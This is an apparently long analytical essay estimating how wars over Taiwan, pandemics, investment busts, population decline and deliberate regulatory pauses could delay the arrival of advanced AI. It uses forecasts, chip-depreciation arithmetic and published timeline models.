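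AI chips typically last only a few years, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out. If they lasted exactly four years and deliveries stopped, only about 1% of the stock would be retired in the first year and 6% by the end of the second, because so much of it is new. The loss would reach 25% after three years, and the rest would go within another year. If installed compute had been growing more slowly, doubling each year, the losses would be 7%, 20% and 47% after one, two and three years.

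For about two years, then, AI developers would have roughly the compute they had when the war began. They might make it last longer, since owners retire chips partly because better ones are on sale, and during a war there would be none to buy.

### How likely an invasion or a blockade is

An invasion could destroy the fabs, while a blockade might leave them standing but cut off. ASPI's *Blockade* distinguishes a blockade, which halts all shipping and air traffic, from a quarantine, which stops only selected vessels. Some form of blockade is the most likely use of force, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*

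Forecasters have answered separate questions about invasion and blockade. On Metaculus, 886 people have forecast *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), but only 90 have forecast *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). Traders can bet on invasion in Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, which pays out according to the Metaculus result. A question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) covers invasion, blockade and lesser attacks. The last column of the table below converts each forecast to a constant yearly chance.

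| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | China will "invade, blockade, or attack" the main island within six months | 1% | 2% |
| casens | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Manifold | May 2025 or later | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | At least 8% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
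| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 70% | 12% |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of six, partly because the low ones cover the next few months or years and the high ones extend to 2030 and beyond. Several American officials also see less risk in the near term. They told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 looked increasingly unlikely, in a report The Straits Times published as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They cited an anti-corruption purge that has left only two active members on China's seven-seat military commission, and Beijing's wish to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. They expect the danger to rise if the governing party wins again.

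Others think the danger is lower still. Liu, in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (2026), argues that many observers overstate the likelihood of war, and ICDS (2026) expects China to hold back in the coming years unless Taiwan crosses one of its red lines, such as declaring independence. The blockade forecasts are the hardest to believe, because a 12% yearly risk would mean about 6% over six months, while RAND's forecasters gave only 1% to a broader set of attacks. Both could be right only if forecasters expected little danger at first and much more later in the decade.

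### How long recovery would take

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites two very different estimates of how long recovery would take. One, from a report, is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from a discussion, is that world microprocessor output would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

The two figures measure different things. A rival could learn to make chips as good as TSMC's long before it could make as many. Even in peacetime and with its own engineers, TSMC took about five years to go from announcing its Arizona project in 2020 to starting production there. Twenty months therefore looks much too short to replace Taiwan's output.

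The 2022 estimate of fifteen years is probably too long for AI chips. It predates TSMC's first working fab in Arizona and assumes the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including the suppliers on which fabs elsewhere depend. It also covers every kind of microprocessor, and AI chips are so profitable that their makers could outbid almost anyone for whatever capacity remained. With three Arizona fabs built by 2028, three to six years seems a more reasonable guess, though nobody has tried to rebuild an industry this complex without the people who know it best.

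In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason considered whether Taiwan would blow up its own fabs, sabotage them or evacuate key staff. They found sabotage more credible than demolition and doubted that an evacuation would work. The most advanced machines might not run properly for even a day without a skilled operator, so China could capture the fabs and still produce very little.

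Developers could also use older chips. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model this way would cost at most 10 to 20 times as much as normal. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, getting 10 to 20 times less compute for the same budget would set a developer back by about two years.

A blockade that ended within weeks would do far less harm than a full-scale conflict. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas, which it imports by sea, so the fabs could run short of power, but they would be intact when shipping resumed. Vision of Humanity estimates the economic cost at $2.7 trillion for a blockade and $10 trillion for a full-scale conflict. Either would also reduce investment in AI.

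### From fewer chips to a later date

In the simple model described earlier, a two-year halt in compute growth delayed transformative AI by only 1.2 years, but that model did not include the chips researchers need for experiments.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), built a model around those experiments. They assume that the supply of compute for experiments, rather than the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Both compute and the length of tasks that AI can complete grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From these facts they derive a rule:

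future growth in task length = future compute growth × (past growth in task length ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, growth in task length halves too. A test of one step of the argument used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, close to the straight line (on logarithmic scales) that the theory predicts. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and with only two families tested, the evidence isn't presented as decisive.

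They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Their scenario contains no war. Applied to one, the rule implies that a two-year halt in compute growth costs roughly two years.

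Gan's model gives a smaller delay because AI does more and more of the research. The period it covers, from an Automated Coder to TED-AI, takes 18 months if compute keeps doubling every six months. In the model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, while improvements in AI make research ten times as fast by the end. By Gan's equations, the period would take about 32 months if compute stopped growing on the first day. If growth resumed after two years, it would take about 30 months, a delay of one year.

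When a halt in chip supply begins matters even more than how long it lasts. A permanent halt that begins nine months into Gan's 18-month timeline adds less than three months. One that begins three months before the end adds about a week, because the necessary chips are already in place by then.

Gan calls these numbers a scenario, not estimates. Which model is more accurate depends on whether AI labor can make up for missing chips. The AI Futures Project found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which counts against the assumption that only compute matters. But if Tadepalli is right that extra compute for experiments explains much of that speedup, Whitfill and his co-authors have the better model.

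### Arrival in 2028 and in 2038

Two hypothetical forecasters make predictions at the end of 2026. If no war intervenes, one expects a SAR at the end of 2028 and the other at the end of 2038. Each calculates the average delay from a Taiwan conflict by multiplying the chance that a conflict starts before her date by the delay it would cause.

For the 2028 forecast, six months is a fair guess at the delay, since most of the chips needed would already be running. For the 2038 forecast, three years is a rough middle value. It is based on three to six years of lost production and on models in which each year of halted growth adds six months to a year of delay. The three rows below use yearly risks from the forecasts above of 2% (RAND), 5% (the Metaculus invasion question) and 12% (the blockade question).

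| Yearly risk | Conflict before end of 2028 | Average delay | Conflict before end of 2038 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.2 months | 22% | 8 months |
| 5% | 10% | 0.6 months | 46% | 17 months |
| 12% | 23% | 1.4 months | 78% | 28 months |

The risk of a war over Taiwan barely changes the first forecaster's median, but even the lowest risk moves the second forecaster's average by most of a year. The three-year delay is the least reliable figure, because by the mid-2030s the United States, Japan and others may have enough fabs for the world to recover within a year of losing Taiwan's. That would cut the second forecaster's delay at 5% risk from 17 months to under 6.

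These figures are for a SAR. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war, but for a stricter milestone that needs far more chips. A war in late 2028 could delay that milestone by years while barely changing the SAR date.

### War for other reasons, and war because of AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes AI forecasters for treating any conflict with China as a conflict about AI. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario, China doesn't blockade the island until 2034, and only after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. But China's claim to Taiwan is far older than the chip industry. Xi Jinping is in his seventies and may want to settle the matter in his lifetime, and China's slowing growth and aging population may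 persuade him not to wait.

Forecasters can leave war out of their models, according to the post, but they should state the omission clearly and estimate the risk if it is large. This is reasonable, but few have done it. Commenters on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a later post, were still asking for a compute forecast that included the loss of Taiwan.

The argument is now weaker for anyone who expects a SAR in 2027. Its author concedes that anyone confident that superintelligence will be nearly complete before 2030 should give it less weight, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast dates earlier. The argument remains strong for forecasters whose medians are in the 2030s.

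Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that AI could itself cause a war over Taiwan. Analysts used to call Taiwan's fabs a "silicon shield" because China needed the chips as much as other countries did. American export controls have since cut China off from the best chips, so it has less to lose from a war. If China's leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, an attack on Taiwan could both achieve unification and slow the United States down. An attack would slow the United States less as chip production moves to Arizona, which gives China a reason to act soon.

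They still regard politics as the main influence on Beijing, and they are unsure whether Chinese leaders think general AI is close. If the race does matter, the added risk should be greatest between now and about 2030, then decline because an attack would no longer cripple American AI. That affects short forecasts most, but the average delay is still modest. Tripling a 5% yearly risk gives a 28% chance of conflict before the end of 2028 and an average delay of under two months.

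War could also speed up AI. Leaders who had paid little attention to AI might start treating it as a weapon and fund it like the Manhattan Project. Money would do little at first, because no government can buy chips that nobody is making, but a government could seize existing chips. Gan assumes that companies spend half their compute on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and the rest on serving customers. If a government moved all the compute that serves customers to research on the day compute stopped growing, the 32 months would fall to 23, only five more than without a war.

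That calculation assumes the data centers survive. *Taiwan war timelines* predicts that a war over AI would bring attacks on fabs and data centers, and argues that enough sabotage on both sides could delay general AI significantly. Iranian strikes on commercial data centers in the Gulf have already interrupted Amazon's cloud service.

### What smaller shocks did in 2025 and 2026

The Iran war tested the effects of a milder supply shock. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

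In April, Epoch AI predicted that even a long closure was unlikely to interrupt AI chip production. Electricity costs TSMC less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs, and chipmakers could outbid other users of helium. Epoch AI worried more about planned data centers in Europe and Asia, and about investment from the Gulf. TSMC's experience fits the prediction. ChinaTechNews' *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026) draws on a July interview in which TSMC's finance chief called the effect manageable, thanks to varied suppliers and safety stocks. The company had just raised its planned investment for the year to $60–64 billion.

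Shortages of power equipment have been harder to fix. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that buyers now wait several years for critical grid equipment. Profits help less here because, however much a company pays for a transformer, it may still have to wait for a factory to build it. Memory and packaging can cause similar delays. Both have few suppliers, and a shortfall in either limits the number of finished AI chips, however many logic chips TSMC makes.

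Export controls provide the closest evidence of what happens when a developer loses access to chips. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had to postpone a model because it didn't have enough. Even so, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick estimated that the best Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones in 2025.

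Chinese developers could learn from American developers who had all the chips they needed, so Chinese progress does not show that chips hardly matter. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If a war cut off everyone's chip supply, there would be no well-equipped leader to learn from.

None of these shocks slowed AI enough to stand out in the 18 months that Todd examined. A trend fitted to those months already includes the effects of shortages of that size, but not the loss of Taiwan's chip supply. AI companies got through 2026 by outbidding other buyers for chips, which works only while chips are available.

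## Pandemics, economic collapse and recovery

Pandemics, world wars and depressions disrupt every industry at once, including those that power and fund AI research, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would slow AI by disrupting one. They usually delay transformative AI, and would prevent it only if the damage were so severe that nobody ever rebuilt what the technology requires.

### How likely large catastrophes are

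In 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that each of several catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The last column shows their combined estimates converted to a constant yearly chance.

| Calamity | Within ten years | Range of answers | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any war | 23% | 18–40% | 2.6% |
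| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% | 2.5% |
| World war | 12% | 5–40% | 1.3% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% | 0.2% |
| Financial crisis | 0.6% | 0.2–2% | 0.06% |

The detailed write-up lists only four answers for world war (10%, 10%, 12% and 40%), with a combined forecast of 15%. An unlisted fifth answer of 5% would explain the table's 12%. Samotsvety combined answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives an outlier less influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the four listed answers is 18%.

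Death tolls are a poor guide to delays in AI. The chance given for a financial crisis that kills a million people is only 0.6% because crashes rarely kill that many directly, but one forecaster put the chance of a crisis happening at 15%. The group put the chance of a solar storm larger than the record one of 1859 at about 7%, but the chance of a storm killing a million people at only 0.2%. A storm that killed nobody could still burn out electrical transformers, which are already scarce.

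### COVID-19 and deadlier pandemics

COVID-19 killed more than a million people in each of 2020 and 2021, yet AI progress continued. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in predicting protein structures that November, and ChatGPT appeared two years later. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to 9,500 in 2020 and 10,400 in 2022.

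The chip shortage of those years mostly hurt industries other than AI. Carmakers cancelled orders in early 2020, then found that electronics companies had taken their production slots. TSMC's revenue grew by about 31% in 2020. Nvidia's data center sales rose from $3 billion in the year to January 2020 to $15 billion three years later, partly because it had bought a networking company. Private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021, according to Stanford University's AI Index, then fell by about a quarter in 2022 as interest rates rose.

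In Whitfill and colleagues' data on OpenAI, compute and task length stayed on trend through the pandemic years. OpenAI released few models in those years, so the data can't rule out a delay of several months, but they do rule out one of several years.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, AI researchers could work from home, and governments let chip factories stay open. Lockdowns increased demand for online services, and low interest rates made it cheap for companies to expand. COVID-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected, and most of those who died were past working age. The 1918 flu killed roughly ten times as large a share of the world's population, including many young adults, so COVID-19 doesn't show what a pandemic that severe would do.

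An engineered pandemic could be worse than either. Its designer could make a pathogen that is both highly lethal and easily spread, which is rare in nature, and release it in several cities at once. If it killed a tenth of working-age adults, staff at power stations, water plants and chip factories might refuse to come to work. Researchers can't work from home without electricity, and a chip factory that loses a few key specialists may stay idle even after the disease has passed.

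Samotsvety's 2.2% estimate for biological weapons comes from only three people, so their close agreement shows little about how uncertain the risk is. One of them cited a Metaculus forecast of about 0.5% for a biological catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people in a year.

Rare, severe pandemics may still matter more to a forecast than common, mild ones. Suppose a natural pandemic delays AI by three months on average and a biological attack delays it by five years. With Samotsvety's probabilities, the expected delay over a decade is 0.7 months from natural pandemics and 1.3 months from biological attacks. A trend that includes 2020 to 2022 already reflects one pandemic, so a forecaster who extrapolates it may need to add only the 1.3 months.

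### World war and nuclear war

Two world wars in a century imply about an 18% chance of another per decade, a little above Samotsvety's aggregate. Much of that risk overlaps with the risk of war over Taiwan. One forecaster put the chance of a world war starting there at 7%, and of one starting anywhere else at 4%. A forecast that already includes the risk of war over Taiwan should therefore add only the 4%.

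Some of the answers are also circular. One forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a war with a million deaths in a year at 60% if it arrived and 25% if it didn't. Together these give a 39% chance of war, close to the highest answer for war in the table. But a war that superintelligence causes cannot delay its arrival. The 25% is a better starting point for estimating delay, although it leaves out wars that governments start because they expect superintelligence.

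A world war would take engineers and materials away from AI, cut trade routes and destroy factories. It might also increase military spending on AI, much as military spending in the Second World War paid for the early computers Colossus and ENIAC. But governments in 1940 could build such machines from parts made at home, whereas no country today can make leading AI chips without foreign suppliers. A long world war is therefore more likely to delay AI than to speed it up, unless the war begins when most of the necessary chips are already running.

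Samotsvety listed nuclear war among the questions it would have liked to answer. Its forecasters estimated some other rare events with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2) if it has happened in s of the last n years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule gives 1.2% for next year and 11% for the next decade. These figures are probably too high, because the rule ignores what people know about deterrence. They cover both the use of a single weapon, which might barely affect AI, and an exchange of thousands.

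A large nuclear exchange would destroy data centers and power grids, and the smoke might cause a famine. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. Critics think the study assumes too much smoke. If it's roughly right, the delay to transformative AI would depend on how long the survivors took to rebuild an industrial economy.

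### How AI progress depends on investment

The compute available to AI developers grows so quickly mainly because they spend more on it each year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine cloud companies, including Chinese ones, will be $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

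Revenue is growing quickly too, from a much lower level. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter, so the company can keep its promises only if its revenue keeps growing.

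Some signs of strain have appeared. The free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four companies, the cash left after they pay for their investments, fell by 70% in a year. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and it made an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and 20% below its plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion, enough for nearly three years at that rate.

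In June, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described how the AI investment boom could end. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) compares the investment to a contest in which each company expects only a few winners, and so spends more than the likely returns to the whole industry would justify. If the returns disappoint, lenders pull back, companies cut their orders, and the losses spread to suppliers and builders with weak finances. The International Monetary Fund also worries about $1.4 trillion of circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases. It ranks an AI correction among the top risks to markets, according to Stan (2026) in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

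### Earlier busts and AI winters

The BIS report lists four investment booms that resemble the current AI boom: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. All of them ended in recessions. That doesn't make a bust certain, because people remember booms as manias when they end badly, and a list of all large investment booms would probably include milder endings.

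Railways and fiber networks survived the financial crashes that hit their investors. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in the early 1840s and more than 6,000 by 1850, although railway shares had lost over half their value. Telecom companies went bankrupt after laying too much fiber in the 1990s, and the cheap capacity they left behind later carried streaming video. AI chips lose their value much sooner than track or fiber. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical investment goes to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. A five-year slump would leave buildings and power connections, but most of the chips would be near the end of their useful lives.

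AI research has had two funding collapses, known as AI winters. The British government cut support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and American military funders became more selective around the same time. The second winter began in the late 1980s, when the market for specialized AI computers collapsed and companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. Each winter lasted roughly five to ten years.

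Researchers kept working on neural networks through the second AI winter, and ordinary computers kept getting faster because businesses and households were buying them. When funding returned, the field had far better hardware that it had not paid to develop. The field might not have that advantage in a new winter, since AI companies now pay for much of the progress in advanced chips.

### From a fall in spending to a delay

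A reader of Todd's newsletter similarly argues that a bust would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which in turn depends on exponential growth in money and staff. The internet in 2001, by contrast, could spread on equipment that companies had already installed.

Whitfill and colleagues' rule that progress in task length is proportional to growth in compute fits a bust better than a blockade. An appendix to their paper shows that the rule still holds when human researchers also contribute to progress, provided that their numbers grow at the same rate as compute. In a bust, companies have less money for both chips and salaries, whereas a blockade leaves researchers in their jobs, so their work might partly make up for the missing chips.

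A bust can take years to reduce the stock of compute, because chips bought earlier remain in use. Suppose purchases have doubled each year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8, and chips last four years. The stock is then 15 units. If purchases fall by half, to 4 units a year, the stock still grows to 18 after one year and 20 after two. It stays at 20 in the third year and drops to 16 in the fourth, when the chips from the last boom year wear out.

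Without the bust, the stock would have reached 20 units in five months. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, three years of slump produce only five months of progress, a delay of about two years and seven months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because this example ignores improvements in chips, and algorithms would keep improving even in a slump. Companies could also move compute from customers to research, though they might do the opposite. *Finance and AI Timelines* expects much slower progress if companies have to rely on their own earnings, and one reply to it points out that the main way for OpenAI to improve its profits would be to cut research.

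A bust would barely affect a forecast of a SAR in 2027 or 2028, since most of the chips for it are already running or on order. If the risk of a bust is 10% a year, which is only a guess, the chance of one before 2038 is about 70%, and a forecast of a SAR in that year would slip by almost two years on average.

Spending could also slow without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using the result. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Forecasters whose models already include this kind of slowdown should add only the risk of a sudden fall in investment.

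A bust would change other risks too. According to *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a crash would probably make people who warned about AI look like alarmists and make new rules harder to pass for some years. If a bust makes regulation less likely, a forecaster shouldn't simply add the delays from the two together.

### Falling population

Economist Robin Hanson expects a much slower interruption. World fertility fell below the replacement rate for the first time in 2023, according to economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in Thompson's interview *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, and population should peak in about 30 years. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy, so a shrinking population would eventually bring innovation almost to a stop.

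Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* turns this into a number. If the economy halves every H years after its peak, its total output from then on is finite, at H/ln 2 times its output in the peak year. An economy that doubles every D years would produce the same total in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. Hanson takes D as 24 years. If women have an average of 1.48 children, H is 60 years and T is 43. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, followed by a pause that might last centuries. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give 58 and 92.

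Readers objected that innovation would slow in proportion to the economy, not "grind to a halt". They are right about any given year, and innovation never quite reaches zero in Hanson's model. But his claim is about total innovation, which after the peak adds up to a few decades' worth. A stronger objection comes from a reader who thinks history shows innovation driving population growth more than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation from a population a tenth the size.

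Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would prevent the pause by replacing the missing people, but he thought it would be hard to build in time. That now looks too pessimistic, since AI is already speeding up AI research. Tyler Cowen, in The Free Press, expects billions of AI agents in a world with far fewer people.

Population decline makes almost no difference to a forecast with a median in the 2030s. It matters if transformative AI has still not arrived by 2080, and it is a reason to expect some long delays to become permanent. Hanson notes that policies to slow AI down would make his deadline harder to meet.

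### Whether survivors would rebuild

None of these disruptions would prevent transformative AI forever unless civilization collapsed and never recovered. Samotsvety notes that a huge volcanic eruption and the Plague of Justinian struck in the same century and humanity survived. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europeans without ending European civilization. This record is somewhat biased because only survivors can look back on it, and none of those disasters struck a society that relied on power grids and global trade.

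The case for recovery is that survivors would still have domesticated crops, books, refined metal in the ruins, and the knowledge that electricity and computers are possible. Even if 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, and farming began independently in several parts of the world when the world's population was much smaller than that.

The main reasons to doubt recovery are that the industrial revolution happened only once, and that it ran on coal near the surface, much of which people have since burned. The scientist Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilization, thinks survivors could industrialize with charcoal and water power, though it would be harder. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks recovery is likely but worries about the loss of accessible coal.

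Developing AI requires more than regaining steam engines. About 2.5 billion people were alive in 1950, shortly before the first microchips. If AI requires an economy with roughly that many people, 80 million survivors whose numbers grew by 1% a year would take about 350 years to reach it. At 0.1% a year, which is still faster than growth over most of human history, they would take about 3,400 years. Both are delays, but in a forecast that ends in 2100 they have the same effect as prevention.

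In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery, at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. He said each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Together they come to about 0.035% a year, which would add 0.3 percentage points to the probability of "never" for someone who expects transformative AI in ten years and 1.7 points for someone who expects it in fifty. Nearly all of that comes from engineered pandemics, the hardest of the three risks to estimate from history.

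## Regulatory pauses and deliberate slowdowns

A war or a crash would interrupt AI research regardless of what developers wanted, but developers can also choose to slow down, or governments can make them. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, and Anthropic announced a delay of its own in November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Forecasters who drop that assumption have to estimate how likely such a slowdown is and how much delay it would cause.

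### What stops and what continues

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of the newest model to improve later ones | Research with older models, training, sales |
| Delayed training run | One large training run | Experiments and work on algorithms |
| Compute cap | Most research and training aimed at more capable AI | Service to customers, safety research |
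| National moratorium | Whatever the law names, in one country | Development everywhere else |
| International ban | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence in member countries | Use of existing AI, small training runs |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei concedes that 14 days is short but argues, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, that it stops a new model from being used immediately to improve the next.

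Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Its researchers are still working on the methods the run will use.

A compute cap affects research more directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. Capping capabilities work at 15% would force the company to move most of the compute used for that work to customers and safety research. An independent auditor would check its records. The hard part is deciding which jobs count toward the cap, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

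A national moratorium could take the form of a cap of zero on the compute used to develop better AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American government could order companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could keep selling their existing products but would have to stop work on better ones. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

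### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project has estimated how several of these measures would change its forecast dates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives medians for the two waiting periods and the delayed run. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's latest takeoff model themselves and measured the delay to superintelligence.

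| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
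| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The 126 days fall inside Lifland's range for TED-AI, but this is only weak confirmation because both estimates come from the same group's modelling. If that modelling exaggerates how much AI speeds up research, it also exaggerates the delay from withholding the newest AI. Lifland calls his numbers highly uncertain. For the longer wait, he also generously assumed that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Under a law that covered only major releases, a company could still improve its research AI in small steps.

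Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would cause a much shorter delay. Of the measures in the table, only the compute cap comes close to a delay of a year or two.

Gan's model, in which quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, provides a rough check on the estimate for the cap. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of a little over four, so the pace falls by about half. By Gan's equations, the period from an Automated Coder to TED-AI would then take 27 months instead of 18, a delay of nine months, which is somewhat less than Larsen and Dean's year. This calculation assumes that companies obey the cap, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks such limits would be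 fairly easy to game.

### Why a pause can cost less or more than its own length

Suppose each new model a company develops doubles the speed of its research. The second model takes six months to develop with the first's help. The third needs the same amount of work but takes three months with the second's help, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. A law then makes the company wait two months before it uses each new model for research.

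| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with the wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| Third | Month 9 | Month 10 | 1 month |
| Fourth | Month 10.5 | Month 12.5 | 2 months |
| Fifth | Month 11.25 | Month 14 | 2.75 months |

The third model is only one month late because the researchers keep working with the first model during the wait and lose only the extra speed that the second would have given them. But the third model then has its own wait, and the lost speed adds up, so by the fifth model the delay is longer than the wait itself. Similarly, in the published estimates, a 60–90-day wait delays SAR by roughly its own length and TED-AI, which comes later, by nearly twice as much.

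Delaying a single run sets progress back much less. The team keeps improving its algorithms and data during the six weeks, so the January run should produce a better model than the November run would have. Lifland thinks the modelled setback of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company trying to keep its lead, but it barely affects when somebody reaches the milestone. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices too, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

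Longer pauses raise a different problem, because chip factories keep working. If research stopped for two years on the first day of Gan's 18-month period while installed compute kept doubling every six months, developers would return to 16 times as much compute. They would finish the remaining work in about six and a half months, so TED-AI would arrive only about a year late. The world would have two more years to prepare, but the period it was preparing for would then pass much faster. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. This objection is much weaker if the pause also stops the stock of chips from growing, because a two-year pause would then delay TED-AI by the full two years.

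A pause can also last longer than planned. Investors may cancel data centers, researchers may take other jobs, and a legislature can renew a one-year ban. None of the modelled delays include these effects.

### How likely a slowdown is

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a request for the ability to slow down, which someone could sign while hoping the tools will never be needed.

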